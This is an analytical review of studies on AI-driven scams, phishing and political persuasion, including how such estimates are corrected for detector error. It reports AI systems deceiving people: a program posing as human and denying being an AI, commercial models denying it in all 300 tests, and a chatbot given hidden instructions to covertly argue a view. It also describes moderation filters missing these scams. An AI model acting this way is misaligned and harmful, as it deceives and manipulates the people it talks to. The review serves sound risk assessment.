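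To pass as human, the program broke long replies into short bursts, added typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. It summarised each day's conversation for later reference and sent a friendly message if the volunteer went quiet. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both the program and the staff followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

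Volunteers trusted the program more than the human, according to a combined score from three questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time). They also sent the program 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". The program's app was installed by 46% of volunteers, and the human's by 18%.

Only 22 people took part, so the percentages represent 10 people who did what the program asked and 4 who did what the humans asked. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65% for the program and from 7% to 39% for the humans. These ranges overlap, but the true rates may still differ. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends on how many people did what one partner asked and refused the other.

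We can't work out that number from the two percentages, but they do limit it. In the case most favourable to the program, all four people who installed the human's app also installed the program's. Six people then complied only with the program and nobody complied only with the human, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. If the two partners persuaded entirely different people, the split is ten to four, and the figure is 18%. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but if even one person complied only with the human, it misses the usual 5% threshold.

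A larger sample wouldn't fix the study's other problems. The human always recommended a puzzle game and the program always recommended a productivity app, so the volunteers may just have preferred the productivity app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest, and those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the chats. The human partners chatted with the volunteers as part of their ordinary jobs. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers, who have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas, may be more persuasive.

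It isn't clear how well the deception worked either. After learning that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, and some volunteers had asked the program whether it was an AI and believed its denial. But random guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so most people had noticed something, even if it hadn't bothered them at the time.

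The results from 22 people support the claim that a model can keep up a false friendship for a week with educated people who have agreed to chat, and earn at least as much trust as a briefly trained human. They are too limited to support an estimate that models are two and a half times as effective as scammers.

### Filters that read one message at a time

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether existing safeguards would have detected the deception. They gave three commercial models the program's instructions to pose as a human and asked each whether it was an AI. The models denied it in all 300 attempts.

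The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building. Human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. The researchers then ran every message through three moderation filters, from Meta, OpenAI and Google. Meta's flagged 2.0% of the conversations, OpenAI's 18.8% and Google's 1.6%, but on inspection every flag was a mistake, so the researchers counted none of the scams as caught. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

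The result of zero is less surprising given that the conversations stopped before anyone mentioned an investment and that two of the filters look for abuse rather than fraud. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of a set of tax scams, which contain open threats. But a filter that checks each message separately cannot detect that a friendly message about lunch is leading to a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged only 0.4% of ordinary chats, so its mistakes were much more common in the scam conversations. This difference deserves a follow-up because the mistakes might help detect scams, unless the scam conversations were simply longer.

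### From a click to a loss

These click rates apply only to emails that get past the spam filter. The Braunschweig researchers had their server put on the filter's list of approved senders. They report that the university's security systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attack, so the text itself was no obstacle, though the volume might have been. Heiding and colleagues estimate that filters start to block a web domain after about 100 emails, so a large campaign has to keep buying new domains. Their own emails went through ordinary filters, which blocked several candidates for the generic email and none of the AI-written ones. They reworded or replaced the blocked emails, so their control group shows how people respond to generic phishing that reaches them. Outside a trial, filters would stop more of the generic emails, so the model's advantage could be larger than the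 click rates suggest.

The samples can also make scams look more or less effective than they are. Most participants in these trials worked or studied at universities, and many were expecting emails of some kind. Romance-baiting scammers look for lonely people with savings and abandon the rest, so even an average sample wouldn't represent their targets. Gressel's volunteers had to chat for 15 minutes a day, so the trial skipped the stage at which most strangers would have stopped replying.

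The size of the request also matters. People who click a link or install a free app may still balk at typing in a password or sending their savings. One of the people who clicked in the Reuters test, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. In the compounds, the most skilled staff make the request for money. No one has tried to reproduce their work with a model in a trial, for ethical reasons.

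Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many clicks on phishing links end in a payment. They instead used a range from online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, and combined it with an industry estimate of $136 per successful attack. From these figures, they calculate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

Much of that advantage comes from how they count labour. They assume the human criminal spends 15 minutes on each generic email and 30 on each expert one, although in their own trial one text went to a whole group. A gang that writes one generic email and sends it to thousands of people spends almost no time on each. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, which is the middle estimate, such an email would bring in about 37 cents and cost one cent to send, while an AI-written email would bring in $1.72 and cost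 five cents. The AI-written email would still earn between four and five times as much, before the cost of building the tool.

The Braunschweig figures, which come from a much larger sample, give a more modest result. Personalisation by a model added about 45 clicks per 1,000 delivered emails. If 0.6% of those clicks led to a payment, the model would have added a quarter of a victim and $37 in losses. If 7.9% did, it would have added between three and four victims and nearly $490 in losses. The range is this wide because none of the trials measured how often a click leads to a payment. Both estimates assume that people who click only because an email is personalised are as likely to pay as those who would have clicked on anything.

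## Measuring persuasion: paid conversations and everyday use

Researchers who study persuasion have to ask people what they think, because a server doesn't record a change of opinion the way it records a click. Nearly all the evidence about persuasion by chatbots comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to talk to the chatbot.

### How a survey experiment works

Participants usually come from an online panel such as Prolific, whose members are paid to answer surveys. They rate their opinion before and after the conversation, as in Akbulut and colleagues' tests of Gemini. A program randomly assigns them either to a chatbot instructed to change their mind or to a control group, which chats about something non-political or watches an unrelated video. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end.

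In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

### Points and standard deviations

Researchers report these effects in units that are easy to misread. Hackenburg and colleagues use "percentage points" to mean points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average rises by ten points, everyone may have moved ten points, or one person in five may have moved fifty, so the rise doesn't show that 10% of people changed sides. Other researchers count the people who support a policy, in which case an effect of ten percentage points does mean that support grew by ten people in every hundred.

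The other common unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the control group to above 64% of it. An effect of 0.034 moves them to above 51%.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

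Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions to see which affected persuasion. Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained a second model on tens of thousands of earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without an account at any AI company, although the method requires many past conversations with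 measured results.

Personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. In the Braunschweig phishing trial, by contrast, personal details nearly doubled the click rate among people with public information about them. Perhaps personal details help more in phishing because the email has to look as if it comes from someone who knows the recipient, whereas an argument about rail fares works about as well without tailoring.

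The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

Talking to a model also shifted people's views between 41% and 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. The message alone still shifted readers' views by about seven points, which matters for influence operations that post text and never get a reply.

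### Advertisements, debaters and canvassers

To judge how much harm chatbots add, we need to compare them with the methods of persuasion that campaigns already use. The 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and found that chatbots only matched campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and found that chatbots were now more persuasive. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, chatbot conversations raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

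On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead took the advertisement's effect from the 2025 study and adjusted for differences between the two samples. On immigration, some of the chatbot's lead over the video may come from the extra time it took. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbot typically wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read.

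Claude models were the most persuasive in both rounds of the study, and Grok was the least. Instructing the models to supply facts, which had worked well for Hackenburg and colleagues, gave no overall advantage. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11, so a technique that works with one model may make another less persuasive.

Skilled people in live conversation are a harder test than a video because they can respond to what the other person says. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, arranged live text conversations on ten British policy questions without telling participants whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, 19 professional fundraisers, and 56 competitive debaters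 who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

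For the coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters.

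This finding may mean that propagandists gain less from using a model. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the humans had to write every reply from scratch. Nobody has tested how much of the AI's lead would remain against a troll farm employee, who can paste from a file of ready-made paragraphs.

Most of the effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A campaign that persuades people in spring can't count on many of them staying persuaded until November, but an effect that lasts for months suggests that participants weren't merely telling the researchers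 what they wanted to hear.

### True and false arguments

Someone can change their mind for good reasons, so a shift in opinion is not in itself harmful. In the 2025 experiments, a model with web access rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to supply facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition.

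Being false doesn't seem to make claims more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims. Telling a large Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. In the contest with human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with opinion change. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

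Propagandists therefore gain little by lying when true claims would make their case, but they can lie with little loss of persuasiveness when true claims wouldn't. These experiments mostly measured opinions on policy, not belief in particular falsehoods, so they can't show how many people came away misinformed. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

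### From opinions to signatures

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can get people to act, which takes more effort than reporting an opinion. They asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, gave their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

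A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The AI had changed opinions more than the professional fundraisers had, and it also raised more money. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

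The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions about the petitions did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Instructing the chatbot to supply facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

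These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, so they don't show that individuals signed petitions they disagreed with. They are also imprecise, because with only eight strategies a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. All eight increased signing by similar amounts (16 to 24 points), which left little variation to correlate. The safer conclusion is that ranking models by how far they shift opinions may not predict which would get people to act.

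A further analysis suggests this is because opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An assessor who measures opinions alone would therefore miss the effect of an influence operation that only spurs existing supporters to act.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic. To study what happens when people choose their own, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a phone app, much like commercial ones. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, the team paid participants to complete tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the service and come to trust it.

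The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in survey experiments. Participants in all three groups could earn $4 a week for holding at least ten conversations on any subject.

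Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give the covert argument a good chance of changing opinions. Few Americans have fixed views on it, and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs, money and automation. In a pilot, one overt conversation with either of the study's models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had moved opinions by more than half a standard deviation.

Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggestions for conversations about money on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the group. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

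| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a ballot-style question (payments of $1,500 a month) | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about basic income per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

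The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. On the ballot-style question, it could plausibly be anything from a 1.6-point shift away from the intended answer to a 3.7-point shift toward it. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

Compared with people who had used the ordinary chatbot, these participants rated theirs as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and didn't send significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks.

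### Receiving a message and accepting it

The idea that people must receive a message before they can accept it comes from the political scientist John Zaller. The two steps correspond to exposure and response in the harm chain, so they multiply in the same way:

> average effect on everyone = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

In survey experiments, researchers make sure that nearly everyone in the treatment group receives the message. In the covert group, the instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who encountered the topic, because some mentions were neutral or hedged. Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the 51-point increase and estimated that the argument moved the people who heard it by 0.068 standard deviations. This assumes that the instruction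 had no effect on anyone who never heard the argument.

If the chatbot had argued its side to everyone in the group, we would expect the effect only to double, which would still be less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. About a factor of two in the tenfold gap comes from the many people who never received the argument, and about a factor of five from how little it persuaded those who did. Velez and colleagues stress how rarely persuasive conversations arise, but by their own figures, the weakness of the argument once delivered mattered more.

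One likely reason is that a passing remark in a chat about household bills exposes people to an argument much less than a whole conversation on the subject does. Whole conversations did shift opinions in an earlier test on the same service, in which the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly argued it was good for mental health. The shift was 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, and 0.10 three weeks later.

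Timing probably explains more of the gap. People answered the survey immediately after the overt conversation, but days or weeks after most of the covert remarks. Among people who had a natural opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. These people weren't a random group, so this is only suggestive. If the overt effect faded as fast as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would also fall to about 0.14 after a month. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so they couldn't compare the two effects at that point.

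It is less clear whether repeating the remarks would persuade people more. The participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings (the top third) received 2.4 times as many persuasive remarks as the bottom third, and their views shifted no more. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the covert effect.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

The covert experiment simulates a company that controls a popular chatbot. Most propagandists don't control one, so they have to pay to get people into a conversation. Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much that would cost.

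They began with their survey experiment on immigration, in which a chatbot and a human video each raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. They tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. Ads bought from Meta, Facebook's parent company, cost $3.68 per conversation, and adding a $1 payment for taking part brought that down to $2.64. Recruiting participants from Prolific cost $2.39. At 5 points per conversation, it takes about 20 conversations to persuade one voter, which costs between $48 and $74.

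As their example of ordinary campaigning, the researchers used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, which cost $50 per thousand views. People pay less attention to these than to a video in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts what share of the effect measured in a survey would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. The resulting effect is 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

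The result depends almost entirely on how much of its survey effect advertising is assumed to keep outside the survey. At the experts' median of 14%, persuading a voter through advertising would cost about $7, far less than with a chatbot. Advertising is cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods if it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect, although they acknowledge that people who came from the Meta advertisements were less willing to engage than the paid panel. Newer models would lower the chatbot's cost per voter, but the figures don't establish that chatbots are the cheaper method.

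It is also hard to get enough people to talk to a chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid advertisement, and only 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the same proportion of 130 million American adults did so, the chatbot would persuade 57,000 voters. Chen and colleagues expect a month of YouTube advertising to persuade 21,000, but they consider 57,000 a likely upper limit for the chatbot because people respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers. A campaign would also have to find and pay more than a million people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot.

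Text messages may be a cheaper way to start conversations between AI and voters. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, and a text can reach people who haven't clicked an advertisement. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested this.

### How far the field result carries

Basic income is only one issue, and the researchers picked it because views on it should be easy to change. They expect an even smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Survey experiments on candidates support that expectation. In American trials that PsyPost describes in *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute conversation moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100, well below the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found on policy questions. Payment for ten conversations a week and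 the added economics prompts probably also gave the chatbot more chances to persuade people than it would have in ordinary life.

Other features of the experiment may have made the danger look smaller than it is. The researchers deliberately gave the chatbot a restrained instruction. They changed only its instructions, without the extra training that can make a model more persuasive, and didn't try steering it towards slanted sources. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have put them on their guard.

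As more people turn to chatbots for political information, chatbots will have more chances to persuade them. So far, these conversations are a small share of use. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% contained a request for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that people mostly want information rather than recommendations. It also found that they ask more as an election approaches, so the September figures may understate use in the final days. People who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

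Even a tiny effect could matter if a company applied it to enough people. If a company had 20 million users who vote, an effect of one percentage point would gain it 200,000 votes on a ballot measure, which could decide a close vote. But the plausible range runs from a loss of 320,000 votes to a gain of 740,000, so the experiment leaves open whether the danger is real. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon thinks AI is unlikely to influence election results much in the near future and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

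A dominant company that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot argue openly. Labeling the arguments as AI-generated might not protect people, since Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that such labels made no difference. But open argument is easy to notice. When Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025, newspapers soon reported it. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could catch subtler attempts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers have become more political. They also expect annoyed users to leave. Their experiment only partly supports this, because people in the covert group said they were less inclined to keep using the chatbot but went on using it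 about as much as everyone else.

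## Counting how much malicious text is machine-written

Outside of trials, researchers don't know which malicious messages a model wrote, and readers often can't tell a model's prose from a person's. To estimate how often criminals and propagandists use models, researchers collect malicious messages and run them through a detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. They then correct the total for the detector's mistakes.

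Someone who knows how often a detector is wrong can estimate the machine-written share of a large collection of messages, even if the detector is unreliable on any single one. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), a study of academic abstracts, suggests that accurate detection may already be impossible for individual texts.

### Mail from before ChatGPT

The best-known estimate comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks, studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

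The researchers had no way to check who wrote any given email. But hardly anyone was writing spam with a language model before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a detector that flags an older email is almost certainly wrong. The researchers ran three detectors on the older emails to measure how often each one wrongly flagged human writing. They also generated a varied set of emails to measure how often each detector recognised a model's writing.

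All three detectors showed a steady rise in machine-written messages after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, the researchers estimated that models wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in April 2025. They call these estimates conservative. A precise detector rarely flags human writing but may miss much machine writing, so the true shares could be higher.

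News reports sometimes merged the two figures. In *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, Greenberg applied the 51% to "all malicious and spam emails". The share was about a quarter as high for business email compromise, where a single message can cost a firm a large sum.

The flagged emails were more formal than the others and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. The researchers conclude that attackers mainly use models to polish their emails and produce variants. The evidence for polishing is partly circular, because detectors tend to flag polished writing whether a person or a model wrote it.

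Barracuda (2026) was still citing the April 2025 estimate in February. The figure reflects what criminals were doing 20 months ago, with much weaker models.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The messages that a detector flags include machine-written ones that it recognised and human-written ones that it got wrong:

> flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

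The detection rate is the proportion of machine-written messages that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of human-written messages that it flags. Solving for the true share gives:

> true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for faulty medical tests, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

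Suppose a detector flags 4,200 of 10,000 emails. It also flags 4% of emails sent before ChatGPT's release and 80% of emails that researchers generated with a language model. The true share of machine-written emails is then (42 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 50%. At that share, the detector would flag 4,000 of the 5,000 machine-written emails and 200 of the 5,000 human-written ones, for a total of 4,200. The uncorrected figure of 42% is too low because the detector missed 1,000 machine-written emails and wrongly flagged only 200 human-written ones.

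The corrected estimate is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty exists because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people. Hao and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they had a large archive of old emails.

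The error rates also have to come from the same detector and the same kind of text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a detector flagged 5 of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before December 2022, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), another detector flagged 92.7% of human-written academic texts from before ChatGPT. Applying the second rate to the invented emails would give a machine-written share of about 400%, which is impossible.

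### When human writing changes

Error rates measured on mail from 2022 apply to mail from 2025 only if people still write in the same way. They may have picked up phrases from chatbots or started using software that tidies their grammar. If the detector in the example now wrongly flags 10% of human-written emails and the researchers still assume 4%, they will overestimate the share of emails that are machine-written.

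| True machine-written share | Share flagged after the change | Estimate that still assumes 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 54% |
| 10% | 17% | 17% |
| 0% | 10% | 8% |

The bias is largest where models write few of the messages, because there are more human-written ones to misjudge. Hao and colleagues' estimate of 14% for business email compromise is therefore less reliable than their 51% for spam. A change in human writing could hardly explain the spam figure by itself, since the detector would have to be flagging about half of all human-written spam.

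Detectors' estimates of machine-written text can rise over time even when people wrote all of it. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trained detectors on human writing from 2010 or earlier, then ran them on human writing from the following decade, before language models were in wide use. The conventionally trained detectors estimated that a growing share was machine-written over the years. *Style as a Confound* also found that several detectors gave higher scores to human-written academic texts from after ChatGPT's release, though it is hard to be sure that no model was used to write them.

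Detection rates can also change, and when they fall, the estimate is too low. *Human-LLM Coevolution* found signs that some academics avoid words associated with chatbots. A newer model may write differently from the ones researchers used to test their detector.

### Caught emails and delivered emails

Hao and colleagues could only study emails that Barracuda had detected. Suppose criminals send 1,000 machine-written emails and 1,000 human-written ones, and a filter stops 600 of the machine-written emails and 900 of the human-written ones. Models wrote 50% of the emails sent, 40% of those caught and 80% of those that reached an inbox. The caught emails therefore understate the machine-written share, though they would overstate it if the filter were better at stopping machine-written emails. Hao told TechRepublic, in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers use AI mainly to evade spam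 filters and reduce errors. If the evasion works, Barracuda's detected emails understate the machine-written share of the spam people receive.

*Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) examines phishing emails that got past filters into employees' inboxes and that the employees then reported. Hoxhunt, the security training company where Baker and Cartier work, collects these emails. For most of 2025, under 5% of them showed signs of AI. The share rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January 2026.

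The low figure for most of 2025 is compatible with the 51% for spam. Hoxhunt's analysts examined a different kind of email and relied on visible clues, such as emojis beside buttons and neatly labelled sections in the underlying code. A plain email that a scammer had polished with ChatGPT would show few of these clues.

The analysts didn't correct for errors. Even so, a constant rate of false alarms can't explain the jump in December, because the same clues appeared in only 4% of November's emails. But phishing arrives in large campaigns, so a few popular templates could account for much of the rise. Once a model has written a template, a gang can send it a million times without using the model again. November's sample was also smaller than the later ones.

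Counts that depend on reports can change for reasons unrelated to criminals' activity. APWG, an industry group that gathers reports of phishing, counted 81,710 email campaigns in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second (APWG, 2026). The group says email systems sometimes prevent users from forwarding phishing emails to it.

Scams sent by text message are even harder to measure. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed examples that people had posted on Reddit, but could not separate human-written messages from machine-written ones.

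### Misleading posts on X

To estimate how much misinformation is AI-generated, researchers need a collection that also includes misinformation made without AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) gathered 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content that people saw tens of millions of times in total. This shows that such content can reach a large audience, but a collection of only AI content can't show what share of misinformation it makes up.

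*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) uses X's Community Notes to calculate how often notes on misleading posts refer to AI-generated content. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note only if users with differing perspectives rate it helpful. The study covers 91,452 posts that received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read the notes and judged that those on 4,577 posts, or 5%, referred to AI-generated content.

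This count consists almost entirely of fake pictures and videos. About 93% of the AI posts contained an image or video, and most of the others linked to or reposted AI-generated content. Users can often explain why a photograph is fake but rarely have grounds to say that a model wrote a paragraph, so Community Notes provide very little evidence about machine-written text.

The 5% figure is uncertain even for pictures. Three research assistants checked 400 posts. They judged 75% of those that GPT-4 Turbo had classed as AI to be AI-generated, along with 22% of those it had classed as something else. If the assistants were right, about a quarter of all the posts were AI-generated, five times the published share. But they agreed with one another only modestly, so their judgements may be no better than the model's.

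Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that misleading AI posts got 10% more views, 11% more reposts and 34% more likes than other misleading posts, after allowing for differences such as media type and the author's follower count. A like doesn't mean that someone was fooled, and in a subset of 3,000 posts, 30% of the AI ones were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the others.

The researchers describe the AI posts as slightly less believable than the others, but the ratings, which also came from GPT-4 Turbo, barely support this. It rated the believability of 45% of the AI posts as high and 32% as low, compared with 42% and 30% of the other posts. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the averages are practically the same.

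A more recent paper, *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), reports much higher figures. It used Community Notes up to January 2026 and classed 16.3% of image cases and 12.8% of video cases as AI-generated. These figures don't mean that the share tripled in a year, because the paper included only posts whose notes mentioned an image or video, and it counted notes whether or not other users had found them helpful. Its roughly 21,800 AI cases make up only 1.2% of the 1.8 million notes it started with, although that percentage is too low because it had to leave out posts that were no longer accessible.

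The trend within their data is more informative. The number of notes on AI-generated images and videos rose steadily, often jumping after the release of a new image or video generator. But the most common kind of visual misinformation was still a real picture or video with a misleading description, which anyone can make without AI. These made up 60% of the image cases and 76% of the video cases.

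*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report that eight AI bots now write half of all Community Notes. Counts based on these notes may become harder to compare from year to year, because bots may choose different posts from those people would.

### Machine-written text in fact-checked posts

*Beyond speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) ran two detectors on social media posts in many languages that professional fact-checkers had examined. It counted a post as machine-written only if one detector's result was certain and the other's did not rule it out. This method flagged 0.93% of posts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from the first months of 2024.

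They conclude that models wrote or altered at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts, because at least 93% of the texts their method flagged in earlier tests were machine-written. But about half or more of the texts in those tests were machine-written. When nearly all the texts are human-written, a much larger proportion of flags will be false alarms. If the method wrongly flagged as many posts in 2023 as it flagged in 2021, about half of the 2023 flags were false alarms.

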